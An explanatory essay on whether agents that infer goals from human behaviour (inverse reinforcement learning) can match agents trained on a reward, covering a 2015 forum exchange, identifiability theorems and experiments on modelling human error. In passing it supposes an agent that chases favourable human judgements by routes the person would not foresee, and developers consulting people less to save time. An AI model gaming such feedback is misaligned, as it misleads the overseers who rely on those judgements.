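# Can AI That Learns Its Goals from Human Behaviour Match Agents Trained Directly on a Reward?

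## What is the question, and where does it come from?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, or agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, which depends on what happens. Over many attempts, its behaviour shifts towards whatever earns more reward. Somebody has to decide what to reward. This is easy in a video game, which already keeps a score. Running a household or a company comes with no score, and a designer who writes one may well write the wrong one. Alternatively, the agent could observe people, infer from their behaviour what they want, and then pursue it more skilfully than they can.

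In 2015, Jacob Cannell and Paul Christiano argued on a web forum about whether agents of this second kind could match agents trained directly on a reward. The exchange was informal, and most of its terms need explaining first.

### One game, three ways to train an agent

In Freeway, a 1981 Atari 2600 game, the player steers a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. Each crossing earns a point, and a car that hits the chicken knocks it back. The state is what the player has seen so far, and the actions are moving up, moving down and staying put. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and a human player has one even though no one could write it out.

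The direct route to a machine that plays such games is to train a policy on the score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this at the company DeepMind for seven other Atari games, at a time when, as Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, recalls, most researchers thought neural networks too slow and too inaccurate to be useful in games. The network's input was the pixels of the last four frames, and its reward at each step was the change in the score. The quantity to maximise was a discounted sum,

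r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes a point now worth more than a point later. To maximise it, the network learned a function Q(s, a): the largest total that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. This function obeys a consistency rule, the Bellman equation. Q(s, a) must equal the expected value of r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), where r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. Training consists of playing, comparing the two sides of the equation, and adjusting the network to shrink the gap between them. Once Q is accurate the policy is simple, since the agent just takes the action with the highest Q. With one set of settings for all seven games, the agent beat every earlier method on six of them and an expert human on three.

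That agent had no world model, which is a learned prediction of what will happen next, given the agent's action. It learned how good each move was but did not learn to predict where the cars would be. An agent with a world model can also plan by simulating several moves before it makes one.

Imitation, or behavioural cloning, does not use the score. In *Deep Apprenticeship Learning for Playing Video Games*, Bogdanovic, Markovikj and colleagues (2015) recorded 500,000 screens from a person playing Freeway, each paired with the button the player pressed. They trained a network for 24 hours to predict the button from the screen. The person scored 32, the imitating network 17, and random play 0. Sarsa, an older RL method that another group had trained on the score, reached 11.

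So on this game, a network that never saw the score beat an agent that had trained on it. Freeway gives a point only after a full crossing, which a beginner pressing buttons at random never completes, whereas the recordings give the network an action to copy at every moment. The Sarsa agent also relied on ready-made visual features, so its 11 points don't show what later RL could do. But imitation is limited too, because it trains the network to copy the player's choices, good and bad, and nothing in that training pushes the network to score above 32.

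Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same recordings as imitation, but instead of predicting which button the player would press, it looks for a reward function, a rule assigning a number to each situation, under which those presses would make sense. A second stage then trains an agent on that reward by ordinary RL, and the two stages together make up the learned-reward route. This route also needs a demonstrator model, an assumption about how the player's goals lead to the player's actions, including mistakes. Suppose the player wants to make crossings but has slow reactions. If the inference goes well, the learned reward is for crossings, and an agent with faster reactions can make more of them than the player did. The inference can also go badly, because the recordings might fit almost as well with a player who simply enjoys dodging cars.

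### The exchange on LessWrong

In *Concept Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kaj Sotala (2015) suggested that machines and humans might organise the world into similar concepts if they learn from similar data. Much of the evidence came from word embeddings, which represent words as points in a many-dimensional space where the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". One reader objected that an AI could understand the word "good" perfectly well and still just force its programmers to say it.

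Cannell (jacob_cannell), an engineer interested in neuroscience, answered that IRL could deal with this. The designers would train a large model to explain human behaviour, with a reward function as one of its components, and then give the AI that component as its goal. Christiano (paulfchristiano), an AI safety researcher, was doubtful, and the two exchanged eleven comments. Christiano started from a puzzle in an earlier essay, where Christiano had asked how anyone could tell a person's mistakes from their aims, even with a complete table of what that person would do in every situation.

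Cannell thought this idealised version fairly easy. Given unlimited computing power, a program to predict a person would take a line or two of code, and a program to extract the person's goals perhaps a few hundred. When Christiano pressed for a concrete model, Cannell wrote out four lines. In slightly tidied notation they are:

world model = p(s, a, s′)

policy(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s, a, s′) [ R(s′) + γ V(s′) ]

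V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a)

Here p(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s′) is the reward for reaching s′, and V is the value of a state to an agent that acts as well as it can from then on. (Cannell's comment has V(s) inside the bracket, but the standard equation, which Mnih and colleagues also use, has V(s′).) The third line adds up the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows, over every possible next state. The second line, where argmax means "the action that gives the largest value", is the demonstrator model. It overrates people by assuming that they always choose the best action available.

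In ordinary RL, the designer supplies R and the equations yield a policy. Cannell proposed using the equations in reverse, so that the learner takes the human's actions as data and searches for the combination of R, p and γ that best explains them.

After writing this down, Cannell saw a difficulty that Christiano had been pointing to. The equations multiply the reward by the world model, so either one can account for behaviour that the other should explain. Cannell's example was a reward that is always 1, with the world model accounting for everything else. In Freeway, the world model could predict that pressing any button other than the one the player pressed would end the game at once. A reward of one point per moment would then explain every press, but it would contain no information about chickens or roads.

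In the same comment, Cannell therefore sketched a second version with more structure. The cortex, the outer part of the brain, does most of the brain's modelling of the world, and neuroscientists know roughly how large its circuits are, so designers could limit the learned world model to that size. They could also train the world model separately, on data that include scenes in which nobody acts, before fitting the whole system to human behaviour. For Freeway, this would mean training it on scenes of traffic before showing it a player. The world model would then be very unlikely to predict that pressing a wrong button stops the game.

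This fixes the half of the problem that lies in the world model. Christiano replied that the learner could instead build the human's behaviour into the reward, by settling on a reward of 1 whenever the last action matches what a human would have done. That would fit the recordings better than assuming the player pursues crossings perfectly, because real players make mistakes. Limiting the world model does less to prevent this. Cannell maintained that the second version still handled it, and pointed out that in an Atari game the true reward is a simple function of what is on the screen. That is a fair answer for Atari, but it depends on knowing in advance that the reward is simple, and nobody knows that about what humans want.

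Cannell did not regard the second version as final either. In the comment introducing it, Cannell also described a "version 100", which would probably need increasingly complex models of human-like brains, and more elaborate training schemes, as priors. A prior is what a learner assumes before it sees any data, and here the assumptions would be about how human minds work. Limiting the size of the circuits would be a first attempt at representing human limitations, and the coarse layout of the brain could be added later. Cannell wrote that, in the limit, the approach seemed to require reverse engineering the brain. When another participant, Wei Dai, later asked about this, Cannell called it more an intuition than a conclusion and mentioned still having much of the IRL literature to read.

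Christiano objected to these increasingly detailed priors, saying that things would "get pretty hairy", and did not know whether the resulting systems would usually be competitive with "the best RL agents that we could design by more direct methods". This doubt is separate from the puzzle about mistakes, because even if the learned reward were correct, the agent might perform worse than its rivals or be much harder to build. Detailed assumptions about the brain help a learner explain a person's behaviour, but it is far from obvious that they help an agent act well, and a team that trains on a score can do without them.

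Cannell had a plan for exceeding human performance. The fitted system contains a reward function and a world model. Because the world model is fitted to human behaviour, it contains only what humans know. The designers would keep the reward function, improve the world model, run it faster, and remove the noise and the limits on planning. For example, a human Freeway player may look two or three cars ahead and press the button a little late, but a successor with the same reward for crossings could predict every car until the clock runs out. The plan depends heavily on the reward being correct, since a stronger planner will pursue any error in the reward as efficiently as it pursues the rest.

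Cannell also proposed an experiment using DeepMind's Atari player. Researchers would hide the score from the agent, infer a reward from recordings of expert humans, and train the agent on that reward. For comparison, they would train the same network to imitate the experts. Cannell expected the imitator to level off at human performance and repeat human errors, and the IRL agent to come close to the original agent trained on the score. Christiano agreed that IRL could probably beat the imitator here, but thought that most or all existing IRL methods, given enough data, would reproduce whatever the expert did most often. Researchers have since run versions of this test.

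### What would it mean to be competitive?

In summing up the discussion, Cannell judged IRL by whether it improved on supervised imitation, while Christiano asked how it compared with the best RL agents. A system could easily meet the first standard but not the second. For example, a Freeway agent that scores 40 has outplayed the human it learned from, but it still loses to an agent that trained on the score and gets a higher one.

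Neither of them said what "competitive" covers. Five years later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gave the most useful definition, which has two parts. Training competitiveness means that a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train its system this way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. A learner that played Freeway flawlessly, but only after a decade of brain research, would be competitive in performance but far from competitive in training. The imitating network has the opposite problem, because it trained in one day but scored only 17 points.

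With that split in hand, Christiano's doubt comes apart into three comparisons, and evidence on one of them may say little about the others.

When the reward is known, as in Freeway, Cannell immediately conceded that IRL can at best match RL given the same resources. Inference can at best recover the score, which the RL agent had from the start. The resources must be the same because recordings of a good player carry information about how to play as well as what to aim for, which is how an imitator could beat Sarsa. A fair test therefore has to give the recordings to both agents or to neither. The true score may also be an inconvenient training signal. Mnih and colleagues replaced every gain in score with +1 and every loss with −1 during training, which made it easier to use the same settings across games, and they accepted that their agent could no longer tell a large bonus from a small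 one.

Most tasks outside games have no known reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) observes that Atari games come with a score and board games with a winner. But the larger aim of the research is to go beyond games, where an agent trained directly on a reward has to use a substitute written by a designer. The comparison is then between the designer's guess at the goal and a goal inferred from behaviour. Cannell's favourite example was an Atari expert told to score as highly as possible without killing any other character. Recordings of the expert's play contain that rule, at least implicitly, but the score does not. An agent trained on the score alone would probably get more points, but it would be doing the wrong thing.

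For general intelligence, Cannell knew of two rewards that a designer could write down without consulting human behaviour. One rewards an agent for keeping its future options open. The other rewards it for getting better at compressing what it observes, which is a kind of curiosity. Cannell suspected that both would be dangerous in a superhuman system. An agent trained on either might still outperform a learned-reward agent on any test of raw ability, so the result of this second comparison depends heavily on who decides how the agents are scored.

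Learning a reward also requires collecting human behaviour, inferring the reward from it, and usually doing a full run of RL afterwards. But training directly on a reward isn't always cheap. Hubinger points out that RL needs a great deal of experience and could be quite expensive in complex environments that are hard to simulate, especially where the agent has to interact with the real world. Mnih and colleagues could train on ten million frames per game because an emulator generated them at almost no cost, but no emulator exists for a task like running a company.

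Human time is harder to save. Later in the discussion under Sotala's post, Wei Dai argued that AIs would think so much faster than people that consulting people would slow them down greatly. Developers would then have a strong incentive to ask as seldom as possible. Those willing to take risks, or content with a simple goal that an AI can learn quickly, could gain a large competitive advantage. Cannell replied that developers already train between 128 and 1,024 copies of a system in parallel, and that the copies could learn from many people at once. That shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the hours of human attention needed, and Cannell later described the remaining problem as a student/teacher ratio. Cannell guessed that one person could supervise a couple of dozen young AIs unaided, and hundreds or even thousands with sophisticated tools for monitoring their thoughts.

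## Why does an accurate model of a person not reveal what the person wants?

Even an unlimited supply of human attention would not be enough on its own to reveal what a person wants. Christiano argued this in the essay behind the exchange with Cannell, using a thought experiment that removes every practical obstacle. The learner has unlimited computing power and a lookup table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem and considered it wide open, and very hard even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

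The table is a perfect model of behaviour. For the Freeway player, it would contain the button presses for every possible situation, including the late presses. An agent that followed it would play exactly as the player does and score 32. To score more, the agent has to depart from the table in some situations, so it needs to know which presses were mistakes.

Making a model of a person more accurate only makes it imitate that person more closely, whereas in most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one. A predictor has to predict people's mistakes along with everything else they do, so nothing in its training separates the mistakes from the rest. An agent can outperform the person only through the part of the model that describes errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair", because that part determines which behaviour the agent keeps and which it discards.

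The error models Christiano knew of were very simple, and most treated a person as a rational agent with some random noise added. Christiano objected that human decisions come from a complicated mess of interacting processes, which evolution shaped for reproduction. A principled answer to what the brain optimises would probably be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to pursue on their behalf. Describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals might be no easier than describing everything they do.

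### One choice, three explanations

A very small example shows the difficulty. Someone chooses between A and B many times and picks A 70% of the time. A common demonstrator model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better options more often, though not always. With two options it gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options, and b measures how closely the choices follow them. At b = 0 the person might as well toss a coin, and at a large positive b the person almost always takes the better option. A probability of 70% requires b(r_A − r_B) to equal ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The data don't determine how to divide that number between the person's rationality and the person's rewards. They don't even show that rewards are involved, since a habit of picking A, added inside the exponential, could supply the whole 0.85.

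| Explanation | b | r_A − r_B | Habit | Predicted share of A | What an optimiser does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, sometimes slips | 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 70% | Always picks A |
| Prefers B, usually gets it wrong | −1 | −0.85 | 0 | 70% | Always picks B |
| Has no preference, only a habit | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 70% | Is indifferent |

All three explanations predict the person's choices equally well, and observing a million more choices would only make the 70% estimate more precise. If the first explanation is right, an agent that always picks A improves on the person by 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.26 per choice. If the second is right, the same agent does worse than the person by the same amount, because the person got B 30% of the time. An imitator would match the person in both cases. So an agent that optimises a reward inferred with the wrong model of the person's errors can do worse than one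 that copies the person.

Different data would help identify some habits. For example, swapping the positions of A and B will show whether the person tends to take whatever is on the left. But no choice data can rule out the second explanation, because reversing the signs of both b and every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged, however many options there are.

Two goals can be exact opposites in a given situation and still lead to the same action. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) gives an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, which Bob can beat only with an unlikely pair of tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds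 the tens.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

Christiano's reward for matching the human's predicted action seems like a cheat, because an agent trained on it would just imitate the human, mistakes included. Armstrong and Mindermann examined whether Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, can rule out such a reward.

They describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner p, their version of a demonstrator model, takes any reward function and returns a policy. It contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person actually follows. As in the easy goal inference problem, the learner already knows π completely.

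Without further assumptions, every reward function fits a person's behaviour, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour anyway. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst regret possible. The person's behaviour can't rule out that function.

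Learners with no assumptions usually fail in this way, and a preference for simplicity usually rescues them. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Three useless pairs turn out to be almost as simple as any pair that fits:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
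- a planner that takes whichever action pays most right now, with Christiano's reward of 1 for matching π and 0 otherwise;
- a planner that takes whichever action pays least right now, with the negative of Christiano's reward.

Let K be the length of the shortest program for any pair that fits. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces π, so a program for π need only be slightly longer than K. A few more lines then build any of the three useless pairs. If the extra code has length at most c, none of the three is longer than K + c, and by definition no pair that fits is shorter than K. Armstrong noted in an informal version of the argument that this extra length does not depend on the person, however complicated they are.

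The same method also produces the opposite of the right answer. For any planner p, there is a planner −p that does with R what p would do with −R, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. If (p, R) is the correct description of someone, (−p, −R) fits their behaviour equally well and adds only two minus signs to the description. The second row of the table is an example of this.

The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since a rigged one could abbreviate the correct pair to a single symbol. The argument also has a larger gap, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that useless pairs come close to the minimum length but only conjectured that the correct pair does not. They reason that a correct pair has to specify every bias exactly. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for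 chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to identify a correct pair.

These grounds are weaker than they look, because the policy π already includes the effect of those digits on every purchase and so is complicated too. If the brain computes a reward and then plans for it imperfectly, the shortest program for π might do the same, and the correct pair could be the simplest of all. Christiano thought this unlikely. In the exchange with Cannell, he expected the simplest model of a person to describe mental processes directly and to put whatever was convenient in the slot marked "reward". The conjecture is therefore plausible but unproven. Even if it is false, the problem with signs remains, because a program that searches for the smallest value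 is about as short as one that searches for the largest.

Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not help much either. Christiano's reward is slow to use because the planner has to call π once for each available action, but the planner that ignores its reward takes no longer to run than π.

### Where the missing information could come from

Cannell wanted to train the world model separately so that it could not account for behaviour that the reward should explain. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result already assumes that the learner knows the environment perfectly, so it holds even if the pretraining is flawless. The learner would also still not know what the person believes. A Freeway player who thinks that cars brake for chickens will walk into traffic, and a learner that assumes the player understands traffic may conclude that the player likes being hit.

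An observer often cannot infer such beliefs from behaviour alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent whose goal is known and which always picks what it expects to work best. In its example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments perform in its patients, and its designers want to use it for people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two world models fit everything observed so far. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. An observer cannot tell which model the AI uses, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose. With a person, the observer is also uncertain about the goals.

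A more promising reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann themselves favour, is to add assumptions about when people are reliable. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as a mistake and cannot come from observation. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and errors, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

It is less clear how many assumptions a machine would need. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one reader thought a few obvious ones would do. That morning, the reader had picked up a knife and made a sandwich rather than using it to stab themselves. Anyone who accepts this as a sensible choice can discard every reward that ranks stabbing higher, and could use many similar examples to rule out many more. Armstrong agreed that a little information eliminates each of the useless pairs, but expected many slightly less useless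 ones to survive. Designers who supplied enough examples to exclude all of those would, in effect, have written the reward by hand. Neither of them had a worked-out set of assumptions to test, so their disagreement is about how much work remains. Armstrong aimed to make IRL work by finding such a set.

Some of the missing information may be in the person's head. If Alice's decision procedure estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad, she wants Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer can tell these cases apart only by knowing what each part of the procedure stands for. That is easy in a program with clearly named variables and much harder in a brain.

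In the idealised problem, asking people what they want provides no new data, because the lookup table already covers everything a person would do after any observation, including how they would answer questions. The learner still needs to know when to trust an answer more than an action, and answers can also be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values shift with the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses several kinds of data, including demonstrations and judgements about which of two sequences of events is better, and shows that several reward functions often fit such data equally well, even when the data are unlimited.

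Asking people is still useful if the designers don't expect the answers to reveal what people want. In the 2015 exchange, Christiano thought that a learner could learn to predict, from what a person perceives, how that person would answer the question "does it seem like things are going well?" This is ordinary prediction, and it does not require separating the person's goals from their mistakes. An agent trained to get favourable answers could find ways to get them that the person would never have thought of. It would also inherit every error in the person's judgement, so the designers would be assuming that people are better at judging results than at producing them.

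In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Charlie Steiner argues that people are physical systems that several different sets of values can describe acceptably, and that none of these sets is a person's "True Values". On this view, an AI should learn how people want it to model them, and should avoid pushing the world into strange situations where the acceptable descriptions conflict. The AI would no longer have to find a single correct description of a person, but it would not be easier to build. Steiner's list of unsolved problems includes how to elicit people's preferences about being modelled and how to turn those preferences into changes in the AI.

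### When the demonstrator model is slightly wrong

Researchers choose a demonstrator model knowing that it is only approximately true. Whether the approximation is good enough depends on how its errors affect the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) provides a way to analyse this. A demonstrator model is robust to a given error if a learner that relies on the model still infers a reward equivalent to the true one when the person's behaviour differs from the model in that way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows which errors the three most common models can tolerate. The first model assumes that people act optimally. The second is Boltzmann rationality, applied to Q(s, a), the long-run value of each action. The third, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people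 trade some reward for keeping their behaviour varied.

If the chosen model is exactly right, unlimited data still leave several rewards possible under the second and third models, but all of them rank every policy in the same order. These rewards can differ, for example, by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole game the additions cancel, apart from a constant −Φ(s₀) that depends only on the starting state, so shaping gives no policy an advantage over another. Under the optimality model, the data identify the best policies but usually not the order of the rest, because a person who makes no mistakes doesn't show which mistakes would be worse.

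All this holds only while the agent acts in the same environment as the person and discounts the future at the same rate. If the person's discount factor γ₁ differs from the agent's, γ₂, the additions no longer cancel. Apart from the constant, each later state s contributes (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s), discounted for delay. In Freeway, let Φ be 1,000 while the chicken waits on the starting kerb and 0 everywhere else. The resulting reward still explains the player's behaviour perfectly, but with γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.98, an agent trained on it collects about 10 points for every moment on the kerb, against 1 point for a crossing, so it never sets off.

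Skalse and Abate proved that the problem arises no matter how close the two discount factors are, because Φ can be arbitrarily large. Changes in how the environment works cause a similar problem. If no press in the original game moves the chicken two lanes at once, the learned reward for such a jump could be any number. That number starts to affect the agent's choices in a new version of the game that allows the jump.

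Errors in the demonstrator model are often worse. With the Boltzmann model, the learner can use the wrong value of b and still rank policies correctly, as long as the value is positive. In the 70% example, using b = 2 would halve the inferred difference between A and B but leave A ahead. Skalse and Abate showed that this is the only error in the Boltzmann model that preserves the full ranking of policies. The same is true of the noise setting in the causal entropy model, while any error in the optimality model can change the ranking.

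A learner that needs only the best policy can tolerate a less accurate model of the person. The Boltzmann model then works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. This condition supports Christiano's prediction that existing IRL methods, given enough data, would reproduce whatever the expert does most often. Because the Boltzmann model assumes that more frequent actions have a higher Q, a learner with unlimited data and no limits on which rewards it may consider will rate the person's most frequent action in each state as the best one. The learner improves on the person by removing random slips, but if a Freeway player usually presses late, it will learn to press late too.

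Restricting the learner to simple rewards can help, because a simple reward for crossings cannot account for every late press. Christiano accepted that this could produce optimal play in Atari games. But the learner would have to give the recordings less weight than an accurate predictor would, and he considered the balance very delicate.

The most discouraging theorems concern very small errors in the demonstrator model. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies the same way. If the model has the discount factor or the workings of the environment even slightly wrong, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, and two rewards that far apart are almost unrelated. This holds for all three models. People's discounting is hard to specify correctly, since behavioural research suggests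 that it does not follow a constant γ. A learner that assumes people understand the world better than they do also has a wrong model of the environment.

These are worst-case results, and the worst case may be rare. The kerb reward is bizarre, and a learner with sensible expectations about rewards might never consider it. A related theorem covers tiny errors in the observed policy, but Skalse and Abate note that its proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which few real people are likely to have. These results show that an approximately correct demonstrator model does not guarantee an approximately correct reward. Experiments with fitted models of human error are needed to measure how large the errors usually are.

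### Settling for narrower goals

Designers can also avoid the general problem by limiting goal inference to narrow domains. Christiano thought the problem solvable in sufficiently narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Goal inference can work for driving from one place to another, but it probably can't work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because the consequences of those decisions spread far beyond any simple domain.

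The theorems fit this division reasonably well. An agent that drives on the same roads as its demonstrators stays close to the conditions in which the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Its passengers are also likely to notice a bad error, since they know where they meant to go. To run a company better than any human, an agent would have to do things no human has done, in situations no demonstration covers, where the data leave the reward most uncertain. Cannell's proposed Atari experiment belongs with the driving case, because the true score is simple and the agent plays the same game as the experts it learned from.

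## Do more realistic models of human error recover better goals?

Skalse and Abate's theorems describe how wrong the inferred goal can be, in the worst case, when the model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong. To find out what usually happens, researchers build a particular human failing, such as short-sightedness, into the model and measure how much the inferred goal improves.

It is hard to test whether a learner has recovered a real person's reward, because nobody knows what that reward is. An experimenter could ask the person, but an experimenter with wrong assumptions about human biases would misread the answers as well as the behaviour. For this reason, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people. They wrote down a reward, gave it to a program with a known flaw, and had a learner infer the reward from the program's behaviour. Most of the evidence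 on inferred goals comes from simulations like this. Experiments with real people usually test whether the model predicts what those people do next, which is easier to check.

### Changing one part of the equation at a time

Cannell's equations describe a person who makes no mistakes:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s, a, s′) [ R(s′) + γ V(s′) ]

A mistake can enter at every part of this line, and Chan and colleagues altered the parts one by one:

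- Replacing the maximum with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality, the usual model.
- Distorting p gives a person who overrates their control over random events, or who expects good luck.
- Distorting R gives a person who feels losses more keenly than gains.
- Replacing the sum of rewards with the largest one gives a person who cares only about the best moment of an experience.
- Shrinking γ, or cutting the calculation off after a few steps, gives a short-sighted person.

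Each altered equation is a demonstrator model. A learner can use it to calculate how likely the observed behaviour is under each candidate reward, and from that, how probable each reward is.

The first test used 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. The learner was given the type and strength of the simulated person's flaw. For every flaw except the distorted sense of gains and losses, flawed behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfect behaviour did at one or more strengths. Chan and colleagues had expected perfect behaviour to be the most informative.

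The choice between A and B shows how this can happen. A perfectly rational person picks A every time, whether A is slightly better or much better. If someone picks A 70% of the time, a learner that knows b is 1 can work out that the gap is 0.85.

In a driving simulator, a program that planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much weight its reward gave to speed. Programs that planned only three or five steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake when that weight was high enough. A learner had to infer which of four possible rewards each program was using. Observing the seven-step program left the learner almost as uncertain as before, while observing the three-step program removed about half of the uncertainty. Chan and colleagues then optimised the inferred rewards and scored the results on the true one. On a normalised scale, the score was 0.86 after learning from the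 seven-step program, 0.94 from the three-step program and 0.98 from the five-step program.

These benefits depend on knowing the person's flaw. In a 5×5 grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one further off, a short-sighted person heads for the small reward because they don't look far enough ahead to consider the larger one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. Such mistakes could make inference worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. But a learner that assumed the right type of flaw often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, even if it got the strength of the flaw wrong. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness also did limited harm.

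How much a small error in the demonstrator model matters also depends on the task. For continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel, Hong and colleagues (2023) proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, cite this as a reason to avoid hand-built models of behaviour. But Hong and colleagues also identified conditions under which the reward error grows only in proportion to the model error, and Chan and colleagues' results with models that got the demonstrator's flaws roughly right look more like this milder case.

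### People who are wrong about the world

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) tried to correct for false beliefs, such as the Freeway player's belief that cars will brake for chickens. They assumed that, apart from a little noise, people act optimally in the world as they imagine it, and they split the inference into two stages.

In the first stage, the learner watches a person perform tasks whose rewards it already knows. Any odd behaviour must then come from the person's beliefs, so the learner looks for the world model that makes the person's actions most likely. In the second stage, it watches the person perform tasks with unknown rewards and runs IRL with that world model in place of the real one.

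A single known task is not enough to identify the person's beliefs, because the learner could explain all their behaviour by assuming they expect every action to lead straight to the target. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because one set of beliefs has to explain the person's behaviour in all of them.

Reddy and colleagues tested the recovery of rewards on a 7×7 grid in which any square could be the target. The simulated user did not know that its controls were scrambled, so pressing "left" might move it down, for example. The learner saw 1,000 demonstrations for each training task. The researchers then optimised the inferred reward and measured how much true reward the resulting policy collected. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user understood the controls, failed to learn the reward. A two-stage method, which first estimated the user's beliefs from tasks with known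 rewards and then used those beliefs in IRL, recovered it accurately. A third method, which estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time, beat random guessing but did much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues connect this weaker performance to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They also found that without known rewards in the first stage, learning the user's beliefs correctly was usually too difficult.

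They then tried the first stage on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the fitted beliefs described a slower game than the real one. An assistant used those beliefs to work out where the player meant each button press to take the craft, then pressed whichever button would take it there in the real game. Players landed successfully much more often with this help. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

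The method found something true about these players that the assistant could act on. But it inferred only where a player wanted to be a moment later, which is far less than a reward, and no agent trained on the result. The beliefs were also simple, with at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks.

### Limited planning, attention and foresight

In the Boltzmann model, the chance of a mistake depends only on how much worse the mistake is, not on how hard the better option is to find. But chess players miss eight-move forced wins more often than two-move ones, although both win the game.

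*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) replaced most of the noise with a budget, the number of steps a person searches before acting. The learner fits the reward together with a probability for each budget. Many search methods compute the answers for small budgets on the way to large ones, so one long search can supply them all, which is faster than searching separately for each budget.

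In a maze experiment, Jacob and colleagues simulated agents with budgets of 1 to 20 steps, heading for five exits of unknown value. The budget model correctly predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. The budget model also recovered the budgets almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that its remaining errors came entirely from the inferred values of the exits. If so, the goal was harder to learn than the budgets, even in a small maze and with the right kind of demonstrator model.

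With real people, the advantage almost disappeared. In one data set of 46,994 rounds from 948 games, a speaker described one of three colours and a listener had to pick it out. The budget was the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player would interpret a word. When Jacob and colleagues fitted a budget for each level of player skill, their model identified the colour in 84.0% of rounds, against 83.9% for a model with Boltzmann noise. When they fitted a budget for each level of difficulty, their model did worse than the Boltzmann model, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

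In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2% of human moves. A rival search model, which varied how far players trusted their first instincts, predicted 43.8%, and plain imitation 42.1%. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players and slower games, as one would expect. But the players' goal was assumed to be winning, rather than inferred from their moves.

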